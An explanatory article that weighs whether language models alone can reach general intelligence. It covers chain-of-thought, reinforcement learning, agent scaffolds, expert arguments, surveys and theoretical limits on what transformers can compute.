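# Are language models enough for general intelligence? The evidence on chain-of-thought, prompting loops and agent scaffolds

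## What a language model, a chain of thought and an agent are

Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and programming assistants such as Codex. Some researchers expect that larger and better-trained language models will amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine whose abilities are as broad as a person's. Many others think a language model is one component of such a machine, and that its builders will have to add memory, tools, some way of checking answers, or a different kind of learning. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as part of the model and what counts as an addition.

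### How a language model produces text

A language model takes in a text and predicts what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. One run of the network from input to prediction is called a forward pass. The tokens enter as lists of numbers, a series of layers transforms those lists, and the last layer outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A small program then picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Generating a page of prose takes several hundred forward passes.

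*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two models. The larger, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training sets, also called weights) and uses 49 billion of them to compute each token. It uses the same 61 layers for every token however hard the problem is, whether the token completes a proverb or a long multiplication.

A model's context window is the text it can take into account when it predicts the next token. The window's size limit, which is one million tokens for DeepSeek-V4, covers both the text the model is given and the text it generates. The weights normally stay fixed while people use a model, so any new information from a conversation exists only as text in the window. Once that text drops out, the model has no access to it unless a program puts it back.

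### Training by prediction and training by reward

Developers set the weights in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the network processes existing text, 33 trillion tokens of it for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At each position, the training program computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection.

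Reinforcement learning, which comes later, has no text to imitate. The model writes answers of its own, something scores them, and the program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an unusually bare version. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. An answer earned a reward if its final result was correct, which a rule could check for mathematics and a compiler with test cases could check for code, and a further reward if it followed the required format. Nobody scored the steps in between. The program compared each answer with the others in its group:

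advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Ignoring the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so training pushes the model towards each right answer with a weight of 1.73 and away from each wrong one with a weight of 0.58. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers also grew much longer, although neither reward depended on length.

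The compiler and test cases in that procedure are verifiers, components that check a proposed answer or action. They are used during training but not when someone later uses the model. Developers can therefore add checking, one of the things a language model supposedly lacks, through training as well as through software around the finished model. They can add tool use in both ways too. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions, then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists do.

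### One bug, fixed three ways

Here is a Python function that should return the last n items of a list:

```python
def last(items, n):
    return items[-n:]
```

It works for n = 1 or n = 2. For n = 0 it returns the entire list instead of an empty one, because Python treats −0 as 0 and starts from the beginning. Suppose a user reports this and asks a language model for a fix.

In the simplest case, the model writes a corrected line straight away, so all the analysis has to happen inside the forward passes that produce those few tokens.

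Alternatively, the model can write some working before its answer: "With n = 0 the slice starts at position 0, so it returns everything. Counting from the front would avoid this, so the slice should start at `len(items) - n`. For three items and n = 0, that is position 3, which gives an empty list." It then writes the answer, `items[len(items) - n:]`. This intermediate text, which the model can read while it writes the rest, is called a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) elicited it by putting worked examples in the prompt. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Answering directly, the model gave 27. With steps, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. The paper explained this partly by the extra computation that steps let a model spend on problems that need it. A reasoning model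 is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought without being asked.

The working above is correct about the reported bug, but the fix is wrong. If someone requests five items from a list of three, `len(items) - n` is −2, and Python returns the last two items, where the old code returned all three. A longer chain of thought might have included that case. Running the code would expose the error if the tests covered it.

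That is what the third way adds. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's programming assistant works. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, instructions and a list of available tools, including a terminal. The model outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to run. If it is a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message without a tool call. For the bug, the model uses one command to edit the file and another to run the tests. The output shows two items instead of three. With that failure now in its prompt, the model writes `items[max(len(items) - n, 0):]`, the tests pass, and the model ends the loop with a closing message.

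A prompting loop is a program that calls a model repeatedly and puts earlier outputs or their results into later prompts. The scaffold is all the software around the model: the loop, the prompts, the tools, any memory and any checks. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, calls the term fuzzy but defines a scaffold as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine, normally excluding changes to the model itself, such as further training. An agent is the model and scaffold together, which can act, receive the result and act again. Usage varies, and Bolin applies "agent" and "harness" to the program without the model. *Language model cognitive architecture*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the model in such a system as a "cognitive engine", with other components that supply goal-direction and fill gaps.

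A current model would very probably fix a bug this small without a scaffold. In this example, the model wrote all the code and chose all the commands, and the scaffold supplied one fact that the model had not worked out for itself. The work is divided the same way on harder jobs, but a large code base has thousands of such facts, which soon outgrow the context window. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version so that work can continue, a step known as compaction.

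### From prompts to agents

These pieces arrived over about four years. The chain-of-thought prompting of Wei and colleagues dates from January 2022, when it helped only models of around 100 billion parameters. In spring 2023, Auto-GPT, a program that ran a language model in a loop towards a goal set by the user, attracted enormous attention. Some people expected scaffolds to bring AGI quickly, but AISafety.info notes that this did not happen. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME exams, against 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. In *2025*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) found trained reasoning in models from nearly every major laboratory. OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex in April 2025. Willison's informed impression, in *The last six months in LLMs in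 five minutes* (2026), is that the turning point for coding came in November 2025, when new models from Anthropic and OpenAI made agents noticeably more useful.

### What "a language model alone" can mean

People who say that a language model alone will or will not reach general intelligence may mean any of four things by "language model". The claim that the model is only a component is harder to defend when the term includes more.

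| Reading of "alone" | What counts as the model | What the component claim then asserts |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | The network, run once | A fixed number of layers cannot do all that general intelligence requires |
| Written steps | The network and its own chain-of-thought within one answer | Room to write is not enough; the system also needs lasting memory, tools or checks |
| Kept history | A reasoning model whose earlier chains of thought stay available on later turns | Access to its own past reasoning is not enough either |
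| Tools and outside memory | The model with a terminal, saved notes and the scaffold that connects them | Only a different kind of learning, or a different kind of network, will do |

The boundaries between these categories are less firm than they look in a table. Even writing a chain of thought requires a program outside the network to append each token and run the next forward pass. Most people count the result as the model's own work because that program adds only the model's own tokens. A prompting loop can also add text from elsewhere, such as a test result.

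Engineers also decide in software whether to keep the history, meaning the model's earlier reasoning. DeepSeek-V4 keeps all earlier reasoning in conversations that involve tools, but in ordinary chat it discards the old reasoning whenever the user sends a new message. Its predecessor, V3.2, discarded it at that point in both settings, so the model had to reconstruct its progress on a long job from scratch. The same V4 weights thus fall under "written steps" in one conversation and "kept history" in another. DeepSeek warns that a scaffold may accidentally lose the benefit of the kept reasoning if it passes tool results to the model as if they were user messages.

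The definition of a language model can change the verdict on a result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Astra's best score was 62.7% under the Standard harness, which carried forward only the notes it had chosen to write down, and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter harness, which kept its earlier reasoning available, with compaction for long games. A reader could take the higher score as a language model succeeding with its normal working memory intact, or as proof that memory had to be added. ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should manage under the Standard harness. When it also let Astra write and run code, it described the outcome as the "combined performance of the model and its tools".

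### Three definitions of general intelligence

The meaning of "general intelligence" is no more settled. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system's ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person. Efficiency here means how little experience the system needs when it meets something new. Despite Astra's near-perfect score, ARC Prize does not claim that the model is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

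The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses an occupational test for its surveys. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in each primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides that standard into ten abilities taken from a psychological theory of human cognition, each worth 10% of the total.

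A system could pass one of these tests and fail another. A system that was trained on every existing office job and ran cheaply would pass the occupational test, but it would fail ARC Prize's if it needed ten thousand rounds of a new card game to reach the level a person reaches in an afternoon. A system that learned new skills as fast as people do, but cost twenty times a professional's wage to run, would pass ARC Prize's test and fail the occupational one. A machine that matched a well-educated adult on all ten abilities would score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test but fall well short of the best tenth of tax lawyers or actuaries. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and describe their target as human-level AI, as distinct from "economy-level" AI.

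The definitions also treat additions to a language model differently. The occupational test applies to a commercial system however it does the work, so a language model inside an elaborate scaffold qualifies as readily as a bare network. Lasting memory matters under this test only if some job requires it. Hendrycks and colleagues include long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information and retain it, among the ten abilities that make up general intelligence. A model that stores nothing new cannot score above 90% on their scale, however well it reasons. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when they wrote but since superseded, scored 57% overall and zero on long-term memory storage.

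## Arguments that a language model is only one component, and how many researchers accept them

Researchers who regard language models as only one component disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks they know too little about the physical world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks they cannot reason reliably without software that follows explicit rules. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says they lack lasting memory and the ability to keep learning. Others expect engineers to supply whatever is missing with fairly ordinary software around the model.

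*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) suggests asking whether developers could close each claimed gap within the current way of building models, or whether the gap is structural, so that no model of this kind will ever close it. LeCun claims a structural gap, while Hassabis's list seems to describe gaps that developers could close. The paper also warns that rising benchmark scores do not show that a model has met the structural requirements, because the available benchmarks do not assess all of them. That is fair, but critics who make this argument have to say what other evidence would count against the gap.

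Critics also say that errors compound over long tasks, that models cannot check their own work and that a predictor has no goals. Those are claims about behaviour, which experimenters can measure directly. The arguments below depend more on what one thinks intelligence requires.

### LeCun: text carries too little about the physical world

LeCun's argument is roughly this:

- To match a person, a system must be able to predict what will happen in the physical world, including the results of its own actions.
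- Text holds only a narrow and abstract part of what people know about that world.
- So a system that learns from text alone will never reach human-level intelligence, however much text it gets.

He supports the claim about text with a calculation, given in full by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available on the internet, and each token takes about 3 bytes to store. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and in that time the optic nerve has carried about 2 megabytes a second to the brain.

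```
Text:    20 to 30 trillion tokens x 3 bytes     = 60 to 90 terabytes
Vision:  16,000 hours x 3,600 seconds x 2 MB    = 115 terabytes
```

LeCun rounds both to 100 terabytes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens come to 99 terabytes, so the estimate still fits a 2026 model. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports a stronger claim from LeCun, that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. The calculation does not establish this, because it shows only that the two volumes of data are roughly equal and does not measure how much either learner gets out of a byte.

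Bytes are a poor measure of that. The sentence "glass breaks when it falls on stone" takes 35 bytes, as much data as a child's vision takes in over about 17 millionths of a second, yet a child might watch for months without seeing it happen. Visual data is also very repetitive. An uncompressed high-definition film runs to about 150 megabytes a second, but a streaming service can send a good copy at less than one megabyte a second. LeCun's defenders can answer that repetition helps a learner, since a child learns what a cup is by seeing the same cup from a thousand angles, but that argument depends on the kind of data rather than the number of bytes.

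The calculation also leaves out how much more language the model has been trained on than a person could read. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 150,000 years to read 20 trillion words.

Children born blind are a harder case for LeCun, because they receive none of the 115 terabytes and still grow up to reason, plan and hold jobs. They do touch things, move around and find out what happens, which suggests that acting in the world matters more than looking at it. AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, takes this position in its chapter on embodied AI. The chapter argues that a system cannot learn how to act in the world by passively observing it through text or video, whereas a robot can test and revise its ideas about cause and effect. It also concedes that a body is not strictly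 necessary for this. If the chapter is right about passive observation, LeCun's plan to train his models on video has the same problem.

LeCun's conclusion, as stated, concerns text alone, but developers already train models on other data. Google, for instance, trains its Gemini models on images, audio and video. LeCun therefore needs a further premise, that the usual training methods will not produce an understanding of the physical world even when the data includes pictures. Scientific American's November 2025 feature *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* gives some support for this, reporting that video generators struggled to make a ball bounce around a scene. Some researchers attribute such mistakes to too little data or computing power, and others to a basic inability of neural networks to generalise. The mistakes are compatible with both explanations.

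LeCun's other evidence comes from robotics. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he pointed out that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, yet nobody has domestic robots or cars that can drive themselves anywhere (Kahn, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, 2026). He is right about the contrast, but expensive hardware and the need for near-perfect safety also help explain it. Its relevance also depends on the definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's test covers only non-physical work, so a system could pass it without being able to load a dishwasher.

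### The world model LeCun proposes instead

LeCun wants to build a different kind of network rather than add parts to a language model. This network, called a world model, predicts how a situation will develop. His design is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) describes it as an attempt to build an internal representation of the environment, whereas a language model mostly learns to continue a sequence of words.

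Take a video of a glass sliding off a table. A model that predicts pixels has to guess where every splinter will land, which is impossible and hardly matters. In a JEPA, a network called an encoder turns the early frames into a list of numbers that represents the scene. An encoder does the same for the later frames, and a predictor tries to compute the later list from the earlier one. Training reduces this error:

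error = distance between predictor(encoder(earlier frames)) and encoder(later frames)

The encoder can therefore leave out the splinters and keep what is predictable, that the glass ends up broken on the floor. The error would also always be zero if the encoder produced the same list for every scene, so the designers have to add something to training that prevents this. For planning, the predictor also takes a proposed action as input. The system can then predict the likely results of several action sequences and choose the one that ends closest to its goal.

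LeCun thinks language models are weakest at planning. Kahn quotes him as saying he cannot imagine agents that are unable to predict what their actions will do. But a programming agent can often do as well by trying an action as by predicting its result. Codex, for example, can edit a file, run the tests and undo the edit if they fail. LeCun's point is much stronger for actions that cannot be undone, such as a self-driving car's turn into another vehicle.

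LeCun has also made an argument that doesn't depend on physics. In May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he argued that current language models are not intelligent because intelligence shows itself in solving new problems without prior training. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. By LeCun's criterion, the result counts against him, at least for small artificial worlds with fixed rules, but it is little evidence about physical objects such as glasses and tables. At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September, he again said that language models were not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, Alliancy reports, though he accepted that a superior machine intelligence would probably arrive eventually.

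He has a financial stake in this argument because his company, AMI, raised a reported $1 billion to build world models, though the executives who argue the opposite have a larger stake.

### Marcus: reliable reasoning needs symbolic machinery

Marcus argues that some operations have to come out right every time, such as checking whether a condition holds and acting accordingly. A language model generates its output according to probabilities, so it will sometimes get such an operation wrong. He concludes that a trustworthy system must use symbolic software for these operations, because it applies explicit rules to explicit symbols. This combination is called neurosymbolic AI.

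Marcus's favourite recent example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he bases his case on the program's leaked source code. At its centre he found print.ts, a 3,167-line component that is largely an if-then conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, inside a deterministic loop. He argues that Anthropic wrote it that way because it could not trust a language model with the job. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, and that scaling had nothing to do with the improvement.

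Marcus counts ordinary conditional statements and loops as symbolic AI. He also counts any case of a model running code, along with DeepMind's AlphaFold, AlphaEvolve, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry. By that standard, almost any software would qualify. Even the small program that picks each token and appends it to the text is a deterministic loop, so every chatbot would be neurosymbolic. An apparently sympathetic commenter on Marcus's article notes that OpenAI surrounded GPT-3 with symbolic logic almost from the start, such as string matching to catch objectionable output. But if GPT-3 was already neurosymbolic in this sense, that cannot be why Claude Code is so much better.

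The branch counts also show only that Anthropic wrote a lot of conditional code, not how much that code contributes to the results. To measure its contribution, someone would have to run the same model with a simpler scaffold, and an older model with the same scaffold. Marcus reports no such comparison. Willison's impression that coding agents became noticeably more useful when new models arrived in November 2025 suggests that the model contributes a good deal to the results.

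A narrower claim, in which "symbolic" means that explicit rules do part of the reasoning about the problem itself, is more interesting and has better evidence. Scientific American describes work by Jiayuan Mao, then a doctoral student at MIT, on questions about scenes, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A neural network recognises the objects, and a symbolic algorithm then works out the relations between them. According to Mao, a purely neural system would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while hers needed 70,000 and reached 92% with 7,000. This is a real reduction, but the designer knew in advance which relations would matter for the task.

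General intelligence offers no such guarantee, and Cyc, the longest attempt to write down the rules for everything, shows how hard that is. The computer scientist Doug Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to encode common sense as logical statements, such as "people love their children". It now holds more than 25 million of them. The MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, who likes symbolic methods where they help, told Scientific American that turning common sense into mathematics was almost surely a bad idea, because everyday rules have so many exceptions.

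Combining the two kinds of system has also been difficult. In 2023 Marcus and Lenat reported asking GPT-3 to translate a sentence into Cyc's language. The sentence was about touching a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The output looked right at first, but in one of its statements the date was what touched the object. GPT-3 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably do far better. That would weaken Marcus's argument for needing Cyc, but not his argument for needing something that checks the translation.

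### Memory: deployed models do not keep learning

People learn a job by doing it. After six months, they know which customers to call first and which figures to distrust, and nobody could have taught them all of this on the first day. A deployed language model usually has fixed weights, so the work it does doesn't change the network. If general intelligence includes this kind of learning, such a model lacks part of it.

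Some of the people who hold this view build language models themselves. Kahn reports that Hassabis said at Davos that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs". The gaps he listed included learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and improved reasoning and planning. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, made a similar point in May. The Decoder reports that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, but that he thinks they still cannot learn from experience. Their criticism carries some extra weight because neither man is selling a rival to language models.

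Despite the gap, Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade in January, and by May he thought it possible within five years.

How serious the gap is depends on how AGI is defined. A system with this gap loses at most a tenth of the marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, so under his definition the gap rules a system out.

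The best reply is that a system can remember without changing its weights, by keeping its history in the context window or in written notes. If an office job generates 30,000 tokens a day in messages, documents and conversation, DeepSeek-V4's one-million-token window would hold 33 working days of it. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls for a single request will fill the window much sooner, and then has to rely on compaction or notes saved to a file.

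Notes work well for facts but less well for skills. An assistant that saves "this client wants prices in euros" will get the currency right next year, but an experienced editor who can often tell which cuts an author will accept would struggle to write down how. The ARC-AGI-3 results are a small example of this, since Astra did much worse when it could carry forward only its notes than when it kept its earlier reasoning. But the results also support the reply, because in both conditions Astra learned games it had no instructions for while its weights stayed the same.

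Developers could also update the weights by training a model further on what happened last month. They already release new versions regularly, so nothing in principle prevents this. In practice, new training can damage old abilities, and a model that serves millions of people might leak one customer's business information to another. These are serious engineering problems, but it is hard to call the gap structural while updating the weights remains an option. Much depends on how much of what people learn at work can be written down in a form that a model can use later.

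### Cognitive architecture: add memory and executive functions

Some people accept most of these arguments and are still optimistic. They argue that a human mind combines quick, automatic judgement with memory and executive functions, which are the abilities to set goals, make plans and notice mistakes. In their view, language models already supply something like the quick judgement on nearly every subject, and engineers can write software for the rest, so the combination should be enough for general intelligence. LessWrong's entry on language model cognitive architectures describes systems that follow this plan, with the model as a "cognitive engine" among other components.

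The usual analogy is with psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast, automatic System One and slow, deliberate System Two. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus compares language models to System One and classical AI to System Two. He expects less from combining them than the optimists do, and thinks the combination would not be enough for a system that can observe something and build a structured representation of how it works. Francesca Rossi and her colleagues at IBM have been exploring a similar design. In *Beyond big models*, Brodsky quotes her example of a language model that generates an answer and a symbolic component that checks whether the answer makes logical sense.

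The analogy between language models and System One has become less accurate in one respect. A single forward pass is fast and automatic, but a reasoning model can use the same network to write out a long solution, find a mistake partway through and start again, which looks a lot like System Two.

Auto-GPT was an early test of the plan in 2023. It ran a language model in a loop with a goal, and it did not lead to AGI. Optimists can reasonably argue that the model was too weak, since the Codex loop that Bolin describes is also fairly simple and does useful work. But if a better model made the design work, then a better model was what had been missing. The model in Codex also decides which command to run next and when the job is finished, so it performs much of the executive function that the architecture was supposed to add.

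Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Scientific American that a system with neural and symbolic parts needs something to decide which to use and monitor how the work is going, rather than having them simply take turns. He thinks AlphaGeometry manages this within geometry. A system that could do it in any field, he added, would be AGI as far as he was concerned. If he is right, adding executive functions is the whole problem, and calling them one more component understates the difficulty.

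### The opposing view: training absorbs the additions

The opposing view is that training will eventually build into the model whatever scaffolds now supply. If developers can score the results of a skill, they can let the model practise it and reward success. Models trained this way have tended to outperform hand-built aids. On this view, most of the supposedly missing components are things that developers have not trained yet.

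Recent developments offer some support for this view. Models once needed worked examples in the prompt to produce chains of thought, but reasoning models now produce them without being asked. Developers such as DeepSeek also now train models to use tools, which used to require detailed instructions in the scaffold.

The older argument behind this comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The bitter lesson". Sutton argued that researchers since the 1950s had repeatedly tried to build human insight into their systems, and that methods using more computing power for search and learning had repeatedly done better. One of his examples was chess, where massive, deep search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, while most computer-chess researchers had been pursuing methods based on human understanding of the game. Asked about neurosymbolic AI in 2025, he told Nature,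 in the feature that Scientific American reprinted, that adding a manually crafted symbolic element was "probably a mistake". The critics' own chess example is Stockfish, the best program today, which pairs a neural network with an explicit tree of legal moves. Sutton's argument is about learning and search in general, so it gives no special support to language models.

The heads of the leading laboratories talk as though the absorption view were correct. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says the company is 70 to 80% of the way to AGI. He also says that better pretraining makes all the later steps easier, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes as it learns by trial and error. At Davos, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. Brockman's percentage isn't based on a defined scale, and both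 men's claims also help promote their companies. Brockman's remark about pretraining is more useful because it suggests why skills might become easier to absorb over time.

This view is limited because a model can learn to use a tool without being able to replace it. Codex's model may choose the right test, but a computer still has to run it. Training also can't supply information the model has never seen, such as what a customer said this morning or what is in a private database. Absorption looks most plausible for planning, working in steps and catching one's own mistakes. It looks least plausible for running code and for remembering particular events, and the memory argument is strongest for the latter.

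Marcus can also reply that the symbolic machinery moved from the finished product to the training process. For mathematics and code, DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason from rewards set by a fixed rule and a compiler, both clearly symbolic. AlphaGeometry learned from synthetic problems produced with a symbolic language. The reply is correct, but it weakens the claim that a finished system needs access to such machinery to reason.

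Marcus argued in a 2022 essay that scaling would not reach AGI, and in an October 2025 lecture he called scaling laws empirical observations that need not continue to hold. Much of the improvement between the essay and the lecture came from reinforcement learning on chains of thought. Both sides can claim that progress, since Marcus can describe it as a change of method and OpenAI as scaling.

### How many researchers agree

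The same ambiguity affects the most widely quoted survey. For its 2025 report, AAAI assembled a panel of 24 experienced researchers, chaired by Rossi, and separately surveyed its wider community. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of survey respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

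The AAAI survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Academia was the main affiliation for 67%, and corporate research for 19%. Just over half came from North America, and about a fifth each from Asia and Europe. People from the laboratories that build the largest models were therefore probably a small part of the sample. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and slightly over 55%, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning. The question on AGI may therefore have had fewer than 475 answers.

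The question was about "current AI approaches", but journalists soon presented it as a question about language models. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of the 475 respondents doubted the scaling up of large language models. Fortune (2025) set the result beside LeCun's remark that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI, and concluded that most academics appeared to agree with him. Some respondents may well have had language models in mind. But someone could answer "unlikely" while thinking either that a language model with better memory would be enough or that language models were useless, and nobody asked respondents whether a language model would be part of the eventual system.

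AAAI's questions on reasoning come closer to Marcus's argument. Asked for the minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques needed for human-level reasoning, 61.8% of those who answered said at least 50%, including 24.8% who said 75% or more. The other 38.2% said 25% or less. It is unclear whether the percentage measures lines of code, computing time or something vaguer. Only 37.4% of the same group thought that reasoning required guaranteed correctness, and only 23.7% thought that it required a formal system and solver. Many of them evidently thought that reasoning needed a large share of symbolic techniques, but not the features that make symbolic systems distinctive.

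The answers are also old for this field. The AAAI project ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, so its respondents had seen at most early reasoning models. OpenAI had not yet released the command-line version of Codex, and the coding agents that impressed Willison were at least seven months away. The panel's list of shortcomings is less dated. The Decoder reports that it included long-term planning, continual learning and structured memory of past events, and Hassabis still named much the same gaps in January 2026.

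In a newer survey, the technology publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers the somewhat sharper question of what AGI would take. It ran the poll online between 1 and 9 October 2026, as the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports. All the researchers had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, some of them preprints. Of the respondents, 52.4% said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods were sufficient and 26.2% said they might be.

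The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the difference between 76% and 52% does not show that scepticism fell. The newer survey also had only 103 respondents. Even for a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, so the survey cannot establish that a majority expects to need a breakthrough. Of the respondents, 23 (22.3%) said that AGI already exists, but only 20 said that current methods are sufficient to reach it, so at least three who said AGI exists did not say that current methods are sufficient.

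## What theory says a transformer can compute with and without intermediate steps

Some critics claim that no amount of training would give a language model certain abilities. Computer scientists have proved a claim of this kind, under certain conditions, for a single forward pass of a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The limits hold whatever weights training produces. Computer scientists have also proved that these limits go away once the transformer can write enough intermediate steps.

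### Why a fixed number of layers is a limit

In each layer of a transformer, attention lets every position in the text collect information from earlier positions, and a small network then processes the result at each position separately. The whole text goes through a layer at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. But a calculation that needs the result of another usually has to wait for the next layer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro does billions of calculations in one pass, but its 61 layers limit how many it can do one after another.

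Theorists study this using circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates without loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. In the three classes of problem that matter here, the number of gates or steps may grow with the input length n like n² or n³, but not like 2ⁿ.

- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input is. A gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates report whether most of their inputs are 1. Adding and multiplying whole numbers are both in TC0.
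- NC1 allows only two inputs per gate, but the depth can grow with log n, the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1. For a million, log n is about 20. Working out whether a long logical formula with nested brackets is true is in NC1.
- P contains everything an ordinary computer program can solve in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n. Solving a system of linear equations is in P.

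Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and every problem in NC1 is also in P. Most theorists believe that each class is larger than the one before, but nobody has proved it. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that even whether TC0 equals P is an open question. Most of the results below about what a transformer cannot do therefore depend on a widely accepted but unproved assumption.

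Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one forward pass can solve only problems in TC0, assuming the numbers inside the network have roughly log n bits of precision. The usual proof of such a bound replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit of fixed depth. The number of layers is fixed too, so the circuit for the whole network also has a fixed depth. Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond anything practical, so more exact arithmetic is unlikely to help.

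If TC0 and P differ, no transformer can solve every system of linear equations in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal also speculate that any network as parallel as a transformer will have similar limits. If so, a new kind of network could avoid them only by giving up some of the parallelism that makes training on trillions of tokens affordable.

### Five cups and a list of swaps

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone swaps them two at a time. The numbers below refer to places in the row.

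```
Start             A B C D E
Swap 1 and 2      B A C D E
Swap 2 and 5      B E C D A
Swap 3 and 4      B E D C A
Swap 1 and 5      A E D C B
```

The problem is harder with ten thousand swaps if the model has to give the final order straight away. Each swap acts on the order left by the previous one, so the obvious method takes ten thousand steps in a row.

A faster method combines the swaps in pairs. Together, the first two swaps move the cup in place 1 to place 5, the cup in place 5 to place 2, and the cup in place 2 to place 1. The other two exchange the cups in places 3 and 4, and those in places 1 and 5. A network can work out both combinations at the same time, then merge them in a second round. Each round halves the list, so ten thousand swaps take 14 rounds.

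Every doubling of the list adds a round, so a long enough list still needs too many rounds for a circuit of fixed depth. A better method might need no extra rounds, but most theorists doubt that one exists. The five-cup problem is among the hardest in NC1, because a TC0 method for it would give a TC0 method for everything in NC1. The four-cup problem is easier, because its rearrangements have enough structure for a TC0 circuit to track them.

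The theorem does not show that a current model must fail on any list it receives. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) constructs a transformer that works in rounds like these and needs no written steps, provided its depth grows with log n. If each round took three layers, a 61-layer network could fit in 20 rounds, enough for about a million swaps. At one token per swap, that would fill DeepSeek-V4's context window. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their limits apply only to sufficiently long inputs, and they do not calculate how long that is for a real model.

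The problem becomes easy if the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap. To produce the next order, it needs only the last order it wrote and the next swap on the list, which it can find by counting the orders it has already written. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so one token could represent each order. Every forward pass does the same small computation, and the number of passes grows with the length of the list.

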